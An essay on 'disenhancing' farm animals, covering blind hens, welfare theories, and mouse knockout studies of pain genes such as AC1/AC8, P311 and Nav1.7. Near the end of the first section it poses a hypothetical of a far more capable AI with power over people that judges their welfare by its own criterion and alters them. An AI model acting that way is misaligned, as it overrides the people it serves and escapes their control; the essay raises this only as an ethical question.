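# Engineering Farm Animals Not to Suffer, and What It Suggests About Redesigning Humans

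## Two ways to end an animal's suffering: change the farm or change the animal

Disenhancement means removing or weakening one of an animal's capacities, by breeding or by genetic change, usually so that the animal suffers less in the conditions it lives in. Scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over whether farmers should use it on livestock. *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare* (Shriver and McConnachie, 2018) reported that commercial agriculture still used no animals engineered for better welfare.

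The usual example is the laying hen. Cages strictly limit her movement. Barns and outdoor runs give her more space, but in a large flock some hens pull out others' feathers and, in bad flocks, peck others to death. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a standing trade-off in egg production. Breeders, feed specialists and housing designers have reduced the pecking but not eliminated it. A 2011 review quoted in the paper found no housing system ideal for hens, partly because richer surroundings also give hens more chances to behave in ways that harm them.

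The building is only one cause of the hen's distress. Hens inherit strong drives that persist when their surroundings change. AlterNet's *Should Farm Animals Be Genetically Modified* (2018) cites factory-farmed chickens that have never stood on soil and still forage in it when they get the chance, as their jungle-fowl relatives do. The pecking she suffers depends on what her flockmates can see and are inclined to do, and the pain depends on her own nerves and brain. Changing any of these changes how much suffering occurs in the same barn. The philosopher Gary Comstock makes the general point in *Harming some to enhance others* (2012) that a chicken's welfare is relative to its environment. In principle, a farmer could improve a bad fit between hen and barn by changing either one.

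An animal's suffering might be ended by changing her conditions, meaning her housing, handling and surroundings, or by changing her inherited nature. In *If one is genuinely concerned with the welfare of non-human animals*, an essay shortlisted for a practical ethics prize at Oxford, Catrin Gibson ends with this contrast and argues that anyone who cares about animals should change the farm to suit them and leave the animals as they are.

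Changing the farm has its own difficulties. Sandøe and colleagues give the example of the enriched cage, which European producers could adopt as they phased out the bare battery cage. It has perches, a nest and a place to dust-bathe, and fewer hens die in it than in many cage-free systems, but plenty of people still object to it because it is a cage. Farmers have also long altered animals after birth to fit buildings. They trim beaks, remove horns, dock tails and castrate piglets, often without painkillers, as Shriver and McConnachie point out. Disenhancement would make the alteration before the animal exists.

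A further option is to stop keeping hens this way at all. Most people who write about disenhancement set this option aside for the sake of argument. Sandøe and colleagues explicitly assume that intensive egg production will continue, and ask whether keeping blind hens would then be morally better than keeping sighted ones.

### Three accounts of how well a life is going

Whether an altered hen is an improvement depends on the welfare criterion, the measure for judging how well a being's life is going. Philosophers and animal scientists use three main criteria.

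Many of them judge an animal's welfare by its feelings. On this view, a hen's life goes well to the extent that she has pleasant experiences and lacks unpleasant ones, and anything else matters only through its effect on those experiences. If a blind hen feels less pain and fear than a sighted one and no less pleasure, she is better off. Sandøe and colleagues start from this account because it allows the strongest case for blind hens. It does not favor every disenhancement, though, because any pleasure the altered animal can no longer have counts as a loss.

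Others judge an animal's welfare by whether it gets what it wants. On this view, a hen's life goes worse if she wants to dust-bathe and has nowhere to do it. For an ordinary hen, judging by preferences and judging by feelings mostly give the same result, but they can differ if breeders produce a hen with no wish to dust-bathe. By the feelings account, she may be missing the pleasure she would have got from dust-bathing, yet by the preference account she seems to be missing nothing, because no wish of hers goes unsatisfied. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that the preference account is too permissive here, which seems right.

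On the remaining account, an animal's welfare depends on whether it lives according to its nature. The American philosopher Bernard Rollin used the Greek word telos for the inherited needs and interests that shape how an animal lives, and the veterinary scientist John Webster calls this "the pigness of a pig". Webster thinks that a stall too narrow for a pregnant sow to behave normally insults her telos even if there is no evidence that she is stressed. Sandøe and colleagues illustrate the strong version, which philosophers call perfectionism, with a neutered cat. Mating is part of what cats do, so a perfectionist can say that the cat has lost something important even though it does not know that anything is missing.

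People who talk about an animal's nature often leave it unclear whether they accept that strong version. Paul Thompson's slides, *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, describe two possible views. One is that the need to move about or act on an inherited drive matters only to the extent that the animal experiences it. The other is that an animal without the drives typical of its species is worse off than its fellows, whatever it experiences. On the first view, the nature account adds little to the other two, but on the second it conflicts with them directly, as disenhancement shows. Sandøe and colleagues place Rollin nearer the first view, even though he brought telos into the debate.

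### From hornless cattle to birds without awareness

The proposals differ enormously in how much they would take away from the animal. One of the milder changes is to produce cattle without horns. Dairy farms routinely remove horns, which is painful, and in 2016 researchers produced hornless dairy cattle by gene editing, which means changing DNA at a chosen place. Other researchers have induced chicken embryos to grow short, blunt beaks much like those farm workers now produce by trimming, and others are looking for ways to make castrating piglets unnecessary. It is a little odd to call a hornless cow "disenhanced", since most cattle on modern farms lose their horns anyway. Shriver and McConnachie, who favour such changes, call the animals "welfare-enhanced". Writers who focus on the lost capacity tend to use the first term, and those who focus on the suffering tend to use the second.

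Using blind hens goes further, because they lack a whole sense, but it needs no gene editing. In 1985 the poultry researchers A. Ali and K. M. Cheng studied a line of chickens that a natural mutation had left blind from hatching, and suggested that egg farms could use such birds. They reported less damage to feathers and combs, though later studies found problems they had not found. The reasoning was that hens unable to see each other will not single each other out as targets. Comstock adds that the whole flock has to be blind, because a single blind hen among sighted ones would be an easy victim.

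Other proposals concern pain, which scientists divide into a sensory side (where the pain is, what kind and how strong) and an affective side (how much the animal minds it). Adam Shriver proposed in 2009 that gene editing might remove the affective side and leave enough of the sensory side for the animal to keep protecting itself. John Wood and colleagues found that people and mice born unable to feel pain have raised levels of the body's own opioids, and that a drug that blocks those opioids can restore the pain. It might therefore be possible to engineer an animal that feels no pain by default but can still feel it when it needs to. Kevin Esvelt suggested this in 2016, initially for laboratory animals.

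The most extreme change would produce an animal that feels nothing because it is not aware of anything. Comstock presented the standard version of this thought experiment at a symposium in Texas in 1992. Gary Varner, who organised the symposium, summarises it in the National Agricultural Biotechnology Council's *Ethics and Patenting of Transgenic Organisms* (1992). Engineers make, in one step, an egg-laying "chicken" whose nervous system can maintain breathing and circulation but is too crude to support consciousness. Shriver and McConnachie describe the same creature as having no eyes, ears or nerve endings, and add that it would be unlikely to injure itself because it would not do anything. Comstock defended animal rights, and his first conclusion was that no rights are at stake in this case, because a creature without consciousness has none.

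But he did not recommend making the bird. Experience with transgenic animals suggested to him that researchers would never succeed in one step, and would first produce many defective birds that were conscious and would have rights. So research with a harmless goal can still be wrong if the only way to reach that goal is to make animals that can suffer. Martha Crouch, a biologist on the same programme, said that she would object even without that problem, because treating what we eat as a machine denies it the dignity of a living individual.

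Comstock recalls in *Vexing Nature?*, a collection of his essays, that he was writing about family farms when he learned that researchers had injected human genes into a pig in 1985. He still ate meat at the time and hoped to settle the question of animals quickly and get back to farming policy, but he found that he could not.

Others predicted birds similar to his. According to United Poultry Concerns, which campaigns on behalf of chickens, Robert Burruss wrote in *The Baltimore Sun* in 1993 that egg and chicken producers would one day keep headless birds attached to industrial heart-lung machines.

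### "Dumb Down" and "Build Up"

In a 2008 article, Thompson, a philosopher of agriculture at Michigan State University, sorted these proposals by method. In the strategy he called "Dumb Down", researchers find the genetic or neurological basis of an ability and remove or disable it to produce animals that lack the ability. In "Build Up", they start with DNA and cells in a dish and assemble something that yields eggs or meat but never has a central nervous system.

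Blind hens and animals that do not mind pain are both examples of Dumb Down. The result is still an animal that can fare well or badly, so we can compare its life with that of an ordinary hen in the same shed. With Build Up, as Valerie Racine observes in her commentary on *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*, there seems to be no sense in which the organism is better or worse off than it would otherwise have been. She leaves open whether this difference between the two approaches matters morally. Comstock's bird does not fit neatly into either category, since its makers start from a chicken and finish with something that has no experiences.

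Thompson's slides subdivide Dumb Down under the heading of "blind chicken" strategies. Breeders might reduce what a bird can sense, eliminate a drive, or alter some behaviour typical of the species. Blindness is an example of the first, while a hen with no urge to peck would be an example of the second, even if she had perfect eyesight. People in this field use "the blind chicken problem" to refer to all of these changes, not only blindness.

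### Who proposed what, 1985 to 2018

The main steps run as follows.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1985 | Ali and Cheng suggest blind hens for commercial egg production. |
| 1992 | Comstock presents his non-conscious "chicken" at the Texas symposium. |
| 1993 | Burruss forecasts headless hens on machines. |
| 1995 | Rollin, in *The Frankenstein Syndrome*, proposes that genetically engineered animals should suffer no more than their parent stock. |
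| 1999 | Sandøe and three co-authors bring blind hens into animal ethics. |
| 2001 | Thompson describes the puzzle on American public radio, and says that almost everyone he asks finds blind chickens "an absolutely horrendous thing to do". |
| 2008 | Thompson distinguishes Dumb Down from Build Up. |
| 2009 | Shriver proposes livestock that do not mind pain. |
| 2011 | Clare Palmer connects disenhancement with the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that an act harms someone who would not have existed without it. |
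| 2014 | Sandøe and colleagues ask whether blind hens refute the view that only welfare matters in our dealings with animals. |
| 2016 | Researchers report gene-edited hornless dairy cattle, and Esvelt suggests pain that can be switched on and off. |
| 2018 | Shriver and McConnachie call for research into gene editing for welfare. |

In his best-known comparison, Thompson wrote in 2008 that altering farm animals is like giving assembly-line workers an aspirin instead of better working conditions. Suppose a government, or an AI far more capable than humans, had great power over people, judged their welfare by its own criterion, and found it easier to alter them than to improve their conditions. Would the reasons that favour using blind hens in crowded sheds also favour altering people? If not, what about people makes the difference?

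## Which genes were proposed as targets, and what happened when mice lost them

Ali and Cheng could study blind hens because a line with the mutation already existed, but anyone who wants livestock that do not mind pain must first find a gene to disable. The candidates come from research on knockouts, animals in which researchers have disabled a chosen gene, nearly all of them mice. The proposal also depends on the fact that a person can feel pain without minding it.

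### Feeling a pain and minding it

The sensory side of pain (feeling it) and the affective side (minding it) usually rise and fall together, so distinguishing them takes unusual cases. *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) relies on evidence from brain scans, brain damage and morphine.

In the scanning study, published in 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised volunteers, put the volunteers' hands in painfully hot water and suggested that the pain was becoming more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, as did activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the inner surface of each half of the brain. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, which registers the location and strength of a sensation, did not follow them.

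Brain damage can separate the sensory and affective sides of pain more dramatically. Ploner and colleagues described a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex who felt something vaguely unpleasant when he was hurt but could not say where it was or what it was like. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate have reported that they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. People on morphine often say something similar, and Shriver points out that the affective pathway has more opioid receptors than the sensory one.

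He concludes that the affective side of pain is what matters for suffering. Doctors give morphine to stop suffering, and they think it has worked when the patient still feels the pain but does not mind it. Insisting that the sensory part is also suffering would contradict the patients.

The anterior cingulate also becomes active when people shift their attention or notice a mistake, so a sceptic could say that the scans show attention to pain rather than its unpleasantness. Shriver replies that this doesn't explain the patients with lesions, or the single cells in the human cingulate that respond specifically to painful stimuli. The reply seems good, but it doesn't settle whether people with a damaged cingulate mind only their pain less or many other things too. This matters when the same region is the target in a farm animal.

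### Testing an animal that cannot answer

The simplest tests on mice time a reflex. Researchers put the mouse on a hot plate, dip its tail in hot water or press a fine calibrated filament against its paw, and record when it pulls away. The spinal cord can produce some of these movements without the brain, so a normal result shows that the animal detects the stimulus and protects itself but reveals very little about whether it minds.

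In the formalin test, researchers inject an irritant into a mouse's hind paw and measure how long it spends licking or flinching. Kim, Descalzi and Zhuo (2010), in *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, divide the response into three phases, which end at ten minutes, about 55 minutes and two hours. The first phase resembles ordinary acute pain, while the later ones depend more on inflammation and on nerves becoming more sensitive. Shriver acknowledges that several scholars do not accept licking as a measure of the affective side of pain, again because the spinal cord may drive much of it.

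Conditioned place aversion comes closer to measuring how unpleasant pain is, because the animal has to act on its experience later, when nothing hurts. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2008), in *Involvement of P311 in the affective, but not in the sensory component of pain*, used a box with two main rooms, one with white walls and the smell of acetic acid, the other with black walls and the smell of cinnamon. On the first day, each mouse explored freely for 20 minutes. On each of the next three days, it spent 35 minutes in one room with no injection and, about four hours later, 35 minutes in the other room after a formalin injection. On the fifth day, it explored freely again. Normal mice now spent much less time in the room where they had been in pain, while mice injected with salt water instead of formalin showed no such change.

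Shriver describes rat experiments that fit the human cases well. Rats with a damaged anterior cingulate still pull a sore paw away from a painful stimulus but stop avoiding the place where it happened. Rats on morphine behave the same way. Johansen and Fields made rats avoid a place without any painful stimulus by injecting an excitatory chemical into the cingulate.

The test depends on memory, so a mouse that minds the pain but cannot remember which room it was in will look just like a mouse that does not mind. The test also gives only a very rough measure of how bad the pain was. It is hard to use for constant pain, because no room is free of it. Researchers who study lasting pain therefore often reverse the procedure and see whether the animal prefers the room where it got a painkiller.

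### AC1 and AC8: pain that does not build up

AC1 and AC8 are enzymes in nerve cells. When a cell receives strong signals, calcium flows in and, with the help of the protein calmodulin, switches both enzymes on. They then make cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that helps strengthen connections between nerve cells. Min Zhuo's laboratory found that an injury strengthens connections in the anterior cingulate and that this strengthening requires the two enzymes.

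Wei, Qiu and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic elimination of behavioral sensitization in mice lacking calmodulin-stimulated adenylyl cyclases*, compared normal mice with mice that lacked the enzymes AC1, AC8 or both. The groups did not differ detectably in tests of acute pain. The researchers then injected the mice with formalin or complete Freund's adjuvant, an oil containing killed tuberculosis bacteria, which keeps a paw inflamed for days. Mice lacking both enzymes responded much less than normal mice, or not at all. They did not develop allodynia, in which an animal pulls away from a light touch that would not normally hurt.

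The team then injected forskolin, a chemical that activates other enzymes of the same family, into the anterior cingulate of the double knockouts, and the allodynia returned. The knockouts had evidently developed working pain circuits and lacked only the signal these enzymes produce. The result also linked the effect to the brain region that human studies connect with the unpleasantness of pain. Shriver says the injection "completely restored persistent pain behaviors", a broader claim than the summary by Wei and colleagues, which reports the return of allodynia.

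Later work from the same laboratory further complicates his reading. Vadakkan, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic reduction of chronic muscle pain in mice lacking calcium/calmodulin-stimulated adenylyl cyclases*, tested the same knockout mice for muscle pain. All the mice stayed on a rotating drum for the same length of time, so muscle weakness cannot explain the results.

| Test | No AC1 | No AC8 | Neither enzyme |
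|---|---|---|---|
| Acute pain (Wei and colleagues) | normal | normal | normal |
| Formalin under the skin (Kim and colleagues) | weaker response | weaker response | much weaker response |
| Allodynia in an inflamed paw (Kim and colleagues) | reduced | normal | absent |
| Formalin in muscle, first ten minutes (Vadakkan and colleagues) | normal | normal | weaker response |
| Formalin in muscle, last phase (Vadakkan and colleagues) | weaker response | normal | weaker response |

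AC1 clearly matters more than AC8. A drug that blocks AC1 also cut licking in normal mice to about a quarter, so an animal does not need to be born without the enzyme to get the benefit.

Vadakkan and colleagues also repeated the forskolin experiment in mice whose muscles they had inflamed with carrageenan, another irritant. Forskolin brought the allodynia back within an hour when injected into the anterior cingulate or the fluid around the spinal cord, but had no effect when injected into the muscle. The groups were small, with three to six mice each, but the spinal effect makes it harder to argue that these mice had lost only the affective side of pain. Allodynia is a lowered pain threshold, which seems at least partly sensory, and the table includes no measure of whether the mice minded the pain.

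These mice are better described as feeling an injury normally when it happens, without their pain building up afterwards. This might be the more attractive change for farm animals anyway. The stump of a trimmed beak or a sow's damaged joints can hurt for a long time, and Kim and colleagues say that such lasting pain has no benefit to the animal, whereas acute pain is essential for survival. Shriver himself says that knocking out AC1 and AC8 would reduce only persistent pain, but that this would still be an improvement.

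The same enzymes also do other jobs. Arakawa, Akkentli and Erzurumlu (2014) note in *Region-Specific Disruption of Adenylate Cyclase Type 1 Gene Differentially Affects Somatosensorimotor Behaviors in Mice* that mice without AC1 fail to form "barrels", clusters of cells in the sensory cortex that each correspond to one whisker. Wei and colleagues list learning and memory among the functions that depend on cyclic AMP. A pig without AC1 would lose everything the enzyme does in pigs.

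### P311: a mouse that licks its paw but does not avoid the room

Sun and colleagues searched the Allen Brain Atlas, a public map of where the mouse brain uses each gene, for genes more active in the anterior cingulate than in the somatosensory cortex. One that stood out was the gene for P311, a very small protein whose function in the brain was largely unknown. They then tested mice that lacked the gene.

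The knockouts reacted normally to heat and pressure. After a formalin injection, they licked and flinched as much as their normal littermates in both the early and late phases. But when 16 normal mice and 16 knockouts went through the same training in the two-room test, only the normal group learned to avoid the room where they had been in pain.

Poor memory could have produced the same result, so Sun and colleagues repeated the training with lithium chloride, which makes a mouse feel ill without causing pain. Ten knockouts and ten normal mice avoided the lithium room about equally. The knockouts could therefore connect a room with a bad experience when that experience was not pain.

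This is the closest thing in the literature to the animal Shriver wanted. The lithium test is a good control, but it may not be sufficient. Mice without P311 breed and survive normally, but they are worse than normal mice at finding a hidden platform in a water maze, and they freeze less when they return to a place where they received a shock. An animal with a mild learning problem might still learn from a strong experience of sickness and fail to learn from formalin. Sun and colleagues also tested only one kind of pain, and they could not tell which part of the brain was responsible, because P311 is present in the amygdala and thalamus as well as the cingulate.

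The P311 results also cast doubt on the case for AC1 and AC8. If Sun and colleagues are right, a mouse can lick its paw at the normal rate for an hour without minding the pain much. Licking is then a poor guide to how much a mouse minds pain, and the reduced licking of the AC1 mice is weak evidence that they minded it less. Shriver proposes both knockouts as steps towards the same animal, although they show almost opposite patterns.

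### How the cortex results have held up

Later work has supported the role of the brain region more than that of either gene. In *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* (2019), researchers damaged the front part of the cingulate in mice and found, as others had in rats, that the region carries the affective side of pain but not the sensory side. *Recruitment of cortical silent responses by forskolin in the anterior cingulate cortex of adult mice* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examines how connections in this region strengthen. It reports that forskolin activated previously silent connections between cingulate cells, and that the change lasted. This supports the mechanism Zhuo's group proposed for AC1 and AC8, but doesn't settle whether that mechanism affects how much an animal minds pain.

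Gregory Corder's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania took a different approach in *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, first circulated in 2024. The team identified the cingulate cells that respond to injury and carry opioid receptors. They then used a virus that let them control such cells from outside, and reproduced morphine's pain relief without signs that the mice found the treatment rewarding. This is probably a better way to separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness than disabling a gene throughout the body, since it acts only on chosen cells in one region. But the treatment is given to adults and their offspring would not inherit it, so a farmer would have to treat every pig.

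*Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* reports negative results for a gene that had looked like a good candidate. Mice with this gene disabled could not make the signalling molecule it encodes, but they licked as much as normal mice after being given formalin and learned just as well to avoid a room with a painfully hot floor.

### Nav1.7 and people born unable to feel pain

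The gene SCN9A encodes Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into pain-sensing nerves and helps them fire. Losing the channel stops the pain signal long before it reaches the cortex, so both the sensory and affective sides of pain disappear.

Genetic Literacy Project's *An 'off button' for pain* (2021) recounts how researchers in 2006 traced the inability to feel pain in three families in northern Pakistan to mutations in SCN9A. James Cox and colleagues, who described the families, had first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof. They examined six other people with the condition. All had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections, which their families noticed only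 because a child limped or stopped using a limb. They could still feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure, but this did not protect them from injury.

Shriver and McConnachie report that animals without a pain signal also tend to injure themselves badly. They add that people who lack the signal have no difficulty feeling pleasure. This matters to anyone who judges welfare by feelings, because it suggests that an animal without pain could still feel pleasure.

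People can live without Nav1.7, but Mohammed Nassar, John Wood and colleagues reported in 2004 that mice with none of the channel anywhere in the body died shortly after birth, apparently because they did not feed. Researchers later found that people and mice without the channel cannot smell, and newborn mice and piglets find their mother's teats by smell. When Nassar and colleagues disabled the gene only in pain-sensing nerves, the mice survived, had higher thresholds for heat and pressure, and showed little or no response to formalin and other inflammatory injections.

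Digital Journal's coverage of Shriver's proposal cited Nav1.7 mice as scientific support, but they are a poor match for it. Shriver wanted an animal that still notices and reacts to an injury, and a Nav1.7 knockout loses much of that reaction. The opioid finding that Shriver and McConnachie describe means that the loss of pain is partly reversible. They add that people and mice without Nav1.7 somehow never build up a tolerance to the raised levels of opioids their own bodies produce, the way patients do to morphine.

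Researchers also want pain treatments for human patients to be reversible. A team at the University of California, San Diego, used CRISPR to deliver the gene for a protein that binds to SCN9A and stops the cell making the channel, without cutting the DNA. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Chronic pain is a pain* (2021), mice got long-lasting relief from several kinds of pain, and one of the researchers said that nobody would want to permanently lose the ability to feel pain.

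### Esvelt's switch

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, wanted to build that reversibility into the animal. In an interview for Nautilus' *Are Animal Experiments Justified*, he asked why scientists, who engineer mice all the time, don't engineer them so that pain is easier to turn off. MIT Media Lab's *Reducing Suffering in Laboratory Animals* estimates that experiments use 100 million mice a year, and says many studies cannot use ordinary painkillers because the drugs would interfere with the biology being examined.

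There are two versions of the idea. In the version Esvelt presented in 2016, the mouse feels no pain unless someone switches it on. In the version that Shriver and McConnachie describe as under investigation, the mouse grows up with normal pain, and someone switches it off with an otherwise inert compound. The second version protects much better against self-injury, because the animal can feel pain as a warning for most of its life.

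Whether a genetic switch can be reversed depends on how it works. Najjar's 2018 thesis, *Towards a more ethical animal model in biomedical research*, which Esvelt supervised, proposes a mouse that researchers could make unable to sense pain before an experiment. A drug would activate Cre, an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between two marker sequences. The deletion is permanent. A post on CASTAC, a blog about the anthropology of science and technology, describes a "Pain-Free Mouse" with a switch that responds to a small molecule such as an antibiotic. Kim and colleagues explain that antibiotic-controlled switches can be reversible because they change whether a cell reads a gene and leave the gene in place.

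On a farm, either kind of compound would help most with pain that comes on a known date. A farmer could give it before castrating a piglet or trimming a beak, though a painkiller would do much the same job, and many farmers do not use one now. Lameness and feather pecking are harder to treat because they can last for months, during which the animal also needs pain to keep it from injuring itself further.

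### From mice to farm animals, and the distress that would remain

None of the experiments above used a pig, sheep, cow or chicken. By 2018 researchers had edited livestock for disease resistance and hornlessness, but Shriver and McConnachie described removing pain as more speculative, with the evidence still coming from mice. Shriver wrote in 2009 that science might be "very close" to livestock with little or no capacity to suffer. He relied partly on Zhou-Feng Chen, who ran the P311 study and told him the protein probably has a similar function in all mammals. Shriver granted that a knockout may have different effects in a more complex species. The gap is bigger for chickens, which dominate the debate. Their brains have no layered cortex like a mammal's, so the evidence about the anterior cingulate does not carry over simply to them.

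Chen also told Shriver that the P311 mice lived in their cages without complications. Shriver considered the caged mice a fair model for sows and veal calves in narrow stalls, which can hardly move and so have little chance to hurt themselves. The mice are a much worse model for hens in open barns, so a pain knockout may be safest in the kind of housing people object to most.

Even a knockout that worked perfectly would deal only with pain. Fear can be reduced separately. When Kim and colleagues disabled another gene, for an enzyme called CaMKIV, mice formed weaker memories of a frightening shock but reacted normally to acute pain and to lasting injury. Presumably an animal could also lose its pain and keep its fear, but the evidence on the pain knockouts is mixed. According to *Gαs, adenylyl cyclase, and their relationship to the diagnosis and treatment of depression*, Krishnan and colleagues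 found that mice without AC1 and AC8 did no differently from normal mice on two standard anxiety tests. But in *Calcium activated adenylyl cyclase AC8 but not AC1 is required for prolonged behavioral anxiety*, Bernabucci and Zhuo (2016) found that losing AC8 abolished the lasting anxiety that mice develop after repeated exposure to a raised, open maze. Some people, such as a Scottish woman named Jo Cameron, feel hardly any pain or anxiety, but her mutation is a different one.

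Separation is the only other kind of distress for which Shriver offers evidence. Dairy cows show signs of distress when farmers take their calves away, about once a year. He cites studies in which mother mammals stopped responding to the cries of their young after researchers removed the anterior cingulate, and some scientists think that parental alarm evolved from the brain systems for pain. But removing a whole region is a far bigger change than disabling P311 or AC1, and nobody in these studies tested the knockouts as mothers. Dulling this distress would also create a problem, because a sow that lies down on a piglet has to care about the squealing enough to get up.

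Hunger, thirst and frustration are even further from what these experiments measured. Faunalytics' *Pain, Animal Research, And Genetic (Dis)Enhancement* summarises a proposal that would extend Shriver's idea to laboratory animals but explicitly leaves out fear and thirst. The P311 mice still avoided the room where lithium had made them ill, so they could still feel at least one unpleasant state other than pain. Farmers commonly restrict the feed of pregnant sows to stop them getting fat, and a sow in a stall cannot turn round or build a nest. Removing P311 would leave her just as hungry and confined.

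## What blind hens and gene-edited livestock show in practice

Researchers have produced farm animals whose bodies or behaviour are better suited to crowded housing, but none that cannot feel pain. They have studied several lines of blind chickens, bred hens that can share a cage without killing each other, and edited the genes of cattle and pigs. These animals are a poor guide to how an animal with its pain genes disabled would fare, but they show how far changing an animal can make up for its living conditions.

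### Ali and Cheng's blind hens

Ali and Cheng studied Rhode Island Reds with the rc mutation, which destroys the light-sensitive cells of the eye. They followed the birds from 20 weeks of age, around when hens start to lay, to 28 weeks. *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) describes what is evidently the same experiment. Ali gave blind and sighted hens either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space each, in two flock sizes, and ran every combination twice.

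The blind hens laid 12.7 per cent more eggs and took 44.1 grams less feed a day, a large saving given that a laying hen usually eats a little over 100 grams. Ali concluded that the blind birds needed less energy for anything other than laying. That may be part of the explanation, but Ali measured the feed that left the trough, including any the hens spilled. The sighted hens had also lost more feathers, and hens that have lost feathers need more food to keep warm.

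The blind hens had less comb damage too, and according to Sandøe and colleagues they showed no feather pecking or cannibalism. Whether they were calmer is less clear. Ali measured a stress hormone, counted white blood cells and weighed adrenal glands, and thought the evidence as a whole suggested less stress in the blind birds. Sandøe and colleagues, summarising the 1985 paper, report no physiological difference. Blind cocks also had trouble mating, which would be a problem for breeders but not for egg farms.

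The egg result has some support from another strain. Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction* describes a flock of naturally blind White Leghorns, called Smokey Joes, at the University of Guelph. They started laying earlier than sighted birds and produced more eggs per cycle. But a hen with poor welfare can still lay well, so the feathers and combs are better evidence of welfare than the eggs.

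### Blind chicks and their sighted siblings

Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, studied much younger birds with a different mutation, beg, which also blinds chickens from hatching. They kept 24 blind and 24 sighted chicks from the same parents in eight pens of six and followed them for 42 days. Keepers made sure the blind chicks could find food and water during the first two weeks.

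Even so, five blind chicks in one pen died at five and six days old. The surviving blind chicks weighed 4.7 per cent less than the sighted chicks at two weeks and 7.4 per cent less at six weeks. They bumped into each other, the walls and the feeders. Unlike the sighted chicks, they also walked in circles, pecked at the air and stared upwards. The sighted chicks spent more of their time pecking at their surroundings than doing anything else, while the blind chicks mostly sat.

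The blind chicks also did less together and were farther apart than the sighted ones. Chickens tend to eat, rest and preen together, and Collins and colleagues scored this on a scale from 0 (everyone doing something different) to 1 (everyone doing the same thing). The blind chicks scored 0.3 and the sighted chicks 0.4. On average, a blind chick was 43 centimetres from its nearest neighbour, compared with about 28 for a sighted one.

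The team also tested how chicks coped with being alone. Each chick spent two minutes separated from its penmates by either see-through wire mesh or solid wood. Sighted chicks peeped more and moved around less behind the wood. Blind chicks behaved much the same behind either barrier, and were slower to start moving than sighted chicks. Extreme fear can make a chicken freeze, so the blind chicks may have been terrified. Collins and colleagues think it more likely that they were barely aware of whether other chicks were nearby, and so were less distressed. This is hard to call a gain, though, since a chick that does not notice its companions' absence probably gets less comfort from their presence.

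Sandøe and colleagues described a follow-up study, led by Kirsty Haldane, that was then unpublished. It seems to have appeared later as *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* (Hocking, Haldane and colleagues, 2015). The study compared beg chickens with sighted White Leghorns and with a third line, rdd, whose birds hatch with some sight and lose it before adulthood. The researchers watched chicks at one, five and nine weeks old, and their parents at 9 to 13 months.

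The adults in both blind lines walked in circles and pecked at the air. The young rdd birds did not, so Hocking and colleagues concluded that birds behave this way in response to complete loss of sight, at whatever age it happens. Sandøe and colleagues report that sighted adult hens spent 21.2 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6 per cent for hens that went blind after hatching and 8.2 per cent for hens blind from hatching. They also report that nearly 30 per cent of the beg chicks died in their first two weeks, compared with 4 per cent of the sighted chicks.

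Sandøe and colleagues infer that a blind hen still wants to peck and to be with other hens, but is worse at both. They think it very implausible that blindness removes her social needs. Disenhancement in general has this problem, because removing an ability does not remove the desires that depended on it, so the animal may end up more frustrated than before.

### Why the studies disagree

Sandøe and colleagues suggest that the sighted hens in the 1985 experiment suffered so much pecking, feather pulling and cannibalism that the blind hens seemed well off by comparison. The sighted hens in the later studies did not have these problems. Collins and colleagues say that the 1985 result may show only that, in some production systems, blindness is "the lesser of two evils".

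If this is right, both results could be true. Blindness harms a hen in any housing, but it also protects her from pecking, which is a danger only in some. Blindness would then be worth having only where pecking is bad enough, which is the kind of housing Ali and Cheng's proposal was meant for. Sandøe and colleagues think it implausible that the balance would ever favour blind hens in modern egg production. That seems a bit too confident, because none of these studies compared blind and sighted hens in a large commercial flock with a serious pecking problem.

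Ali and Cheng started with birds 20 weeks old, so they did not count any chicks that had already starved because they could not find the feeder. A fair comparison would run from hatching to slaughter and feed the chicks as a commercial hatchery does, without the special training that the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh gives its blind lines.

The mutations also differ in their effects beyond blindness. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, returned to the rc line with eight groups of 45 birds, half of them blind. The blind and sighted birds weighed the same up to ten weeks, unlike in the beg line. The blind chicks soon found food and water, which the preprint attributes to their circular walking, a habit that Collins and colleagues counted as abnormal.

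The preprint's main test was tonic immobility, in which a frightened chicken held on its back goes rigid and stays that way after the handler lets go. Staying rigid longer is a standard sign of greater fear. Blind birds were harder to put into this state and generally came out of it sooner. By ten weeks, however, this was true only of males, and blind females, the sex that egg farms keep, stayed rigid about as long as sighted birds. According to the preprint, the rc mutation also disrupts a messenger molecule used throughout the brain, which might suppress the response itself, so blind birds could be just as frightened but show it less.

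Farmers already limit what their birds can see. Collins and colleagues note that producers have traditionally kept laying hens and turkeys in very dim light to reduce pecking, and that dim light is associated with less activity, lower body weight and less coordinated flocks. Blindness would make the limit on hens' sight permanent and more severe.

### Muir's hens

William Muir of Purdue University tried changing the hens' behaviour rather than their senses. Breeders usually pick the hens that lay the most, but in a shared cage this can backfire, because a hen may do well partly by attacking her cagemates. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, a review, explains that a bird's genes affect the performance of the birds around her as well as her own, which breeders miss if they look only at her own record.

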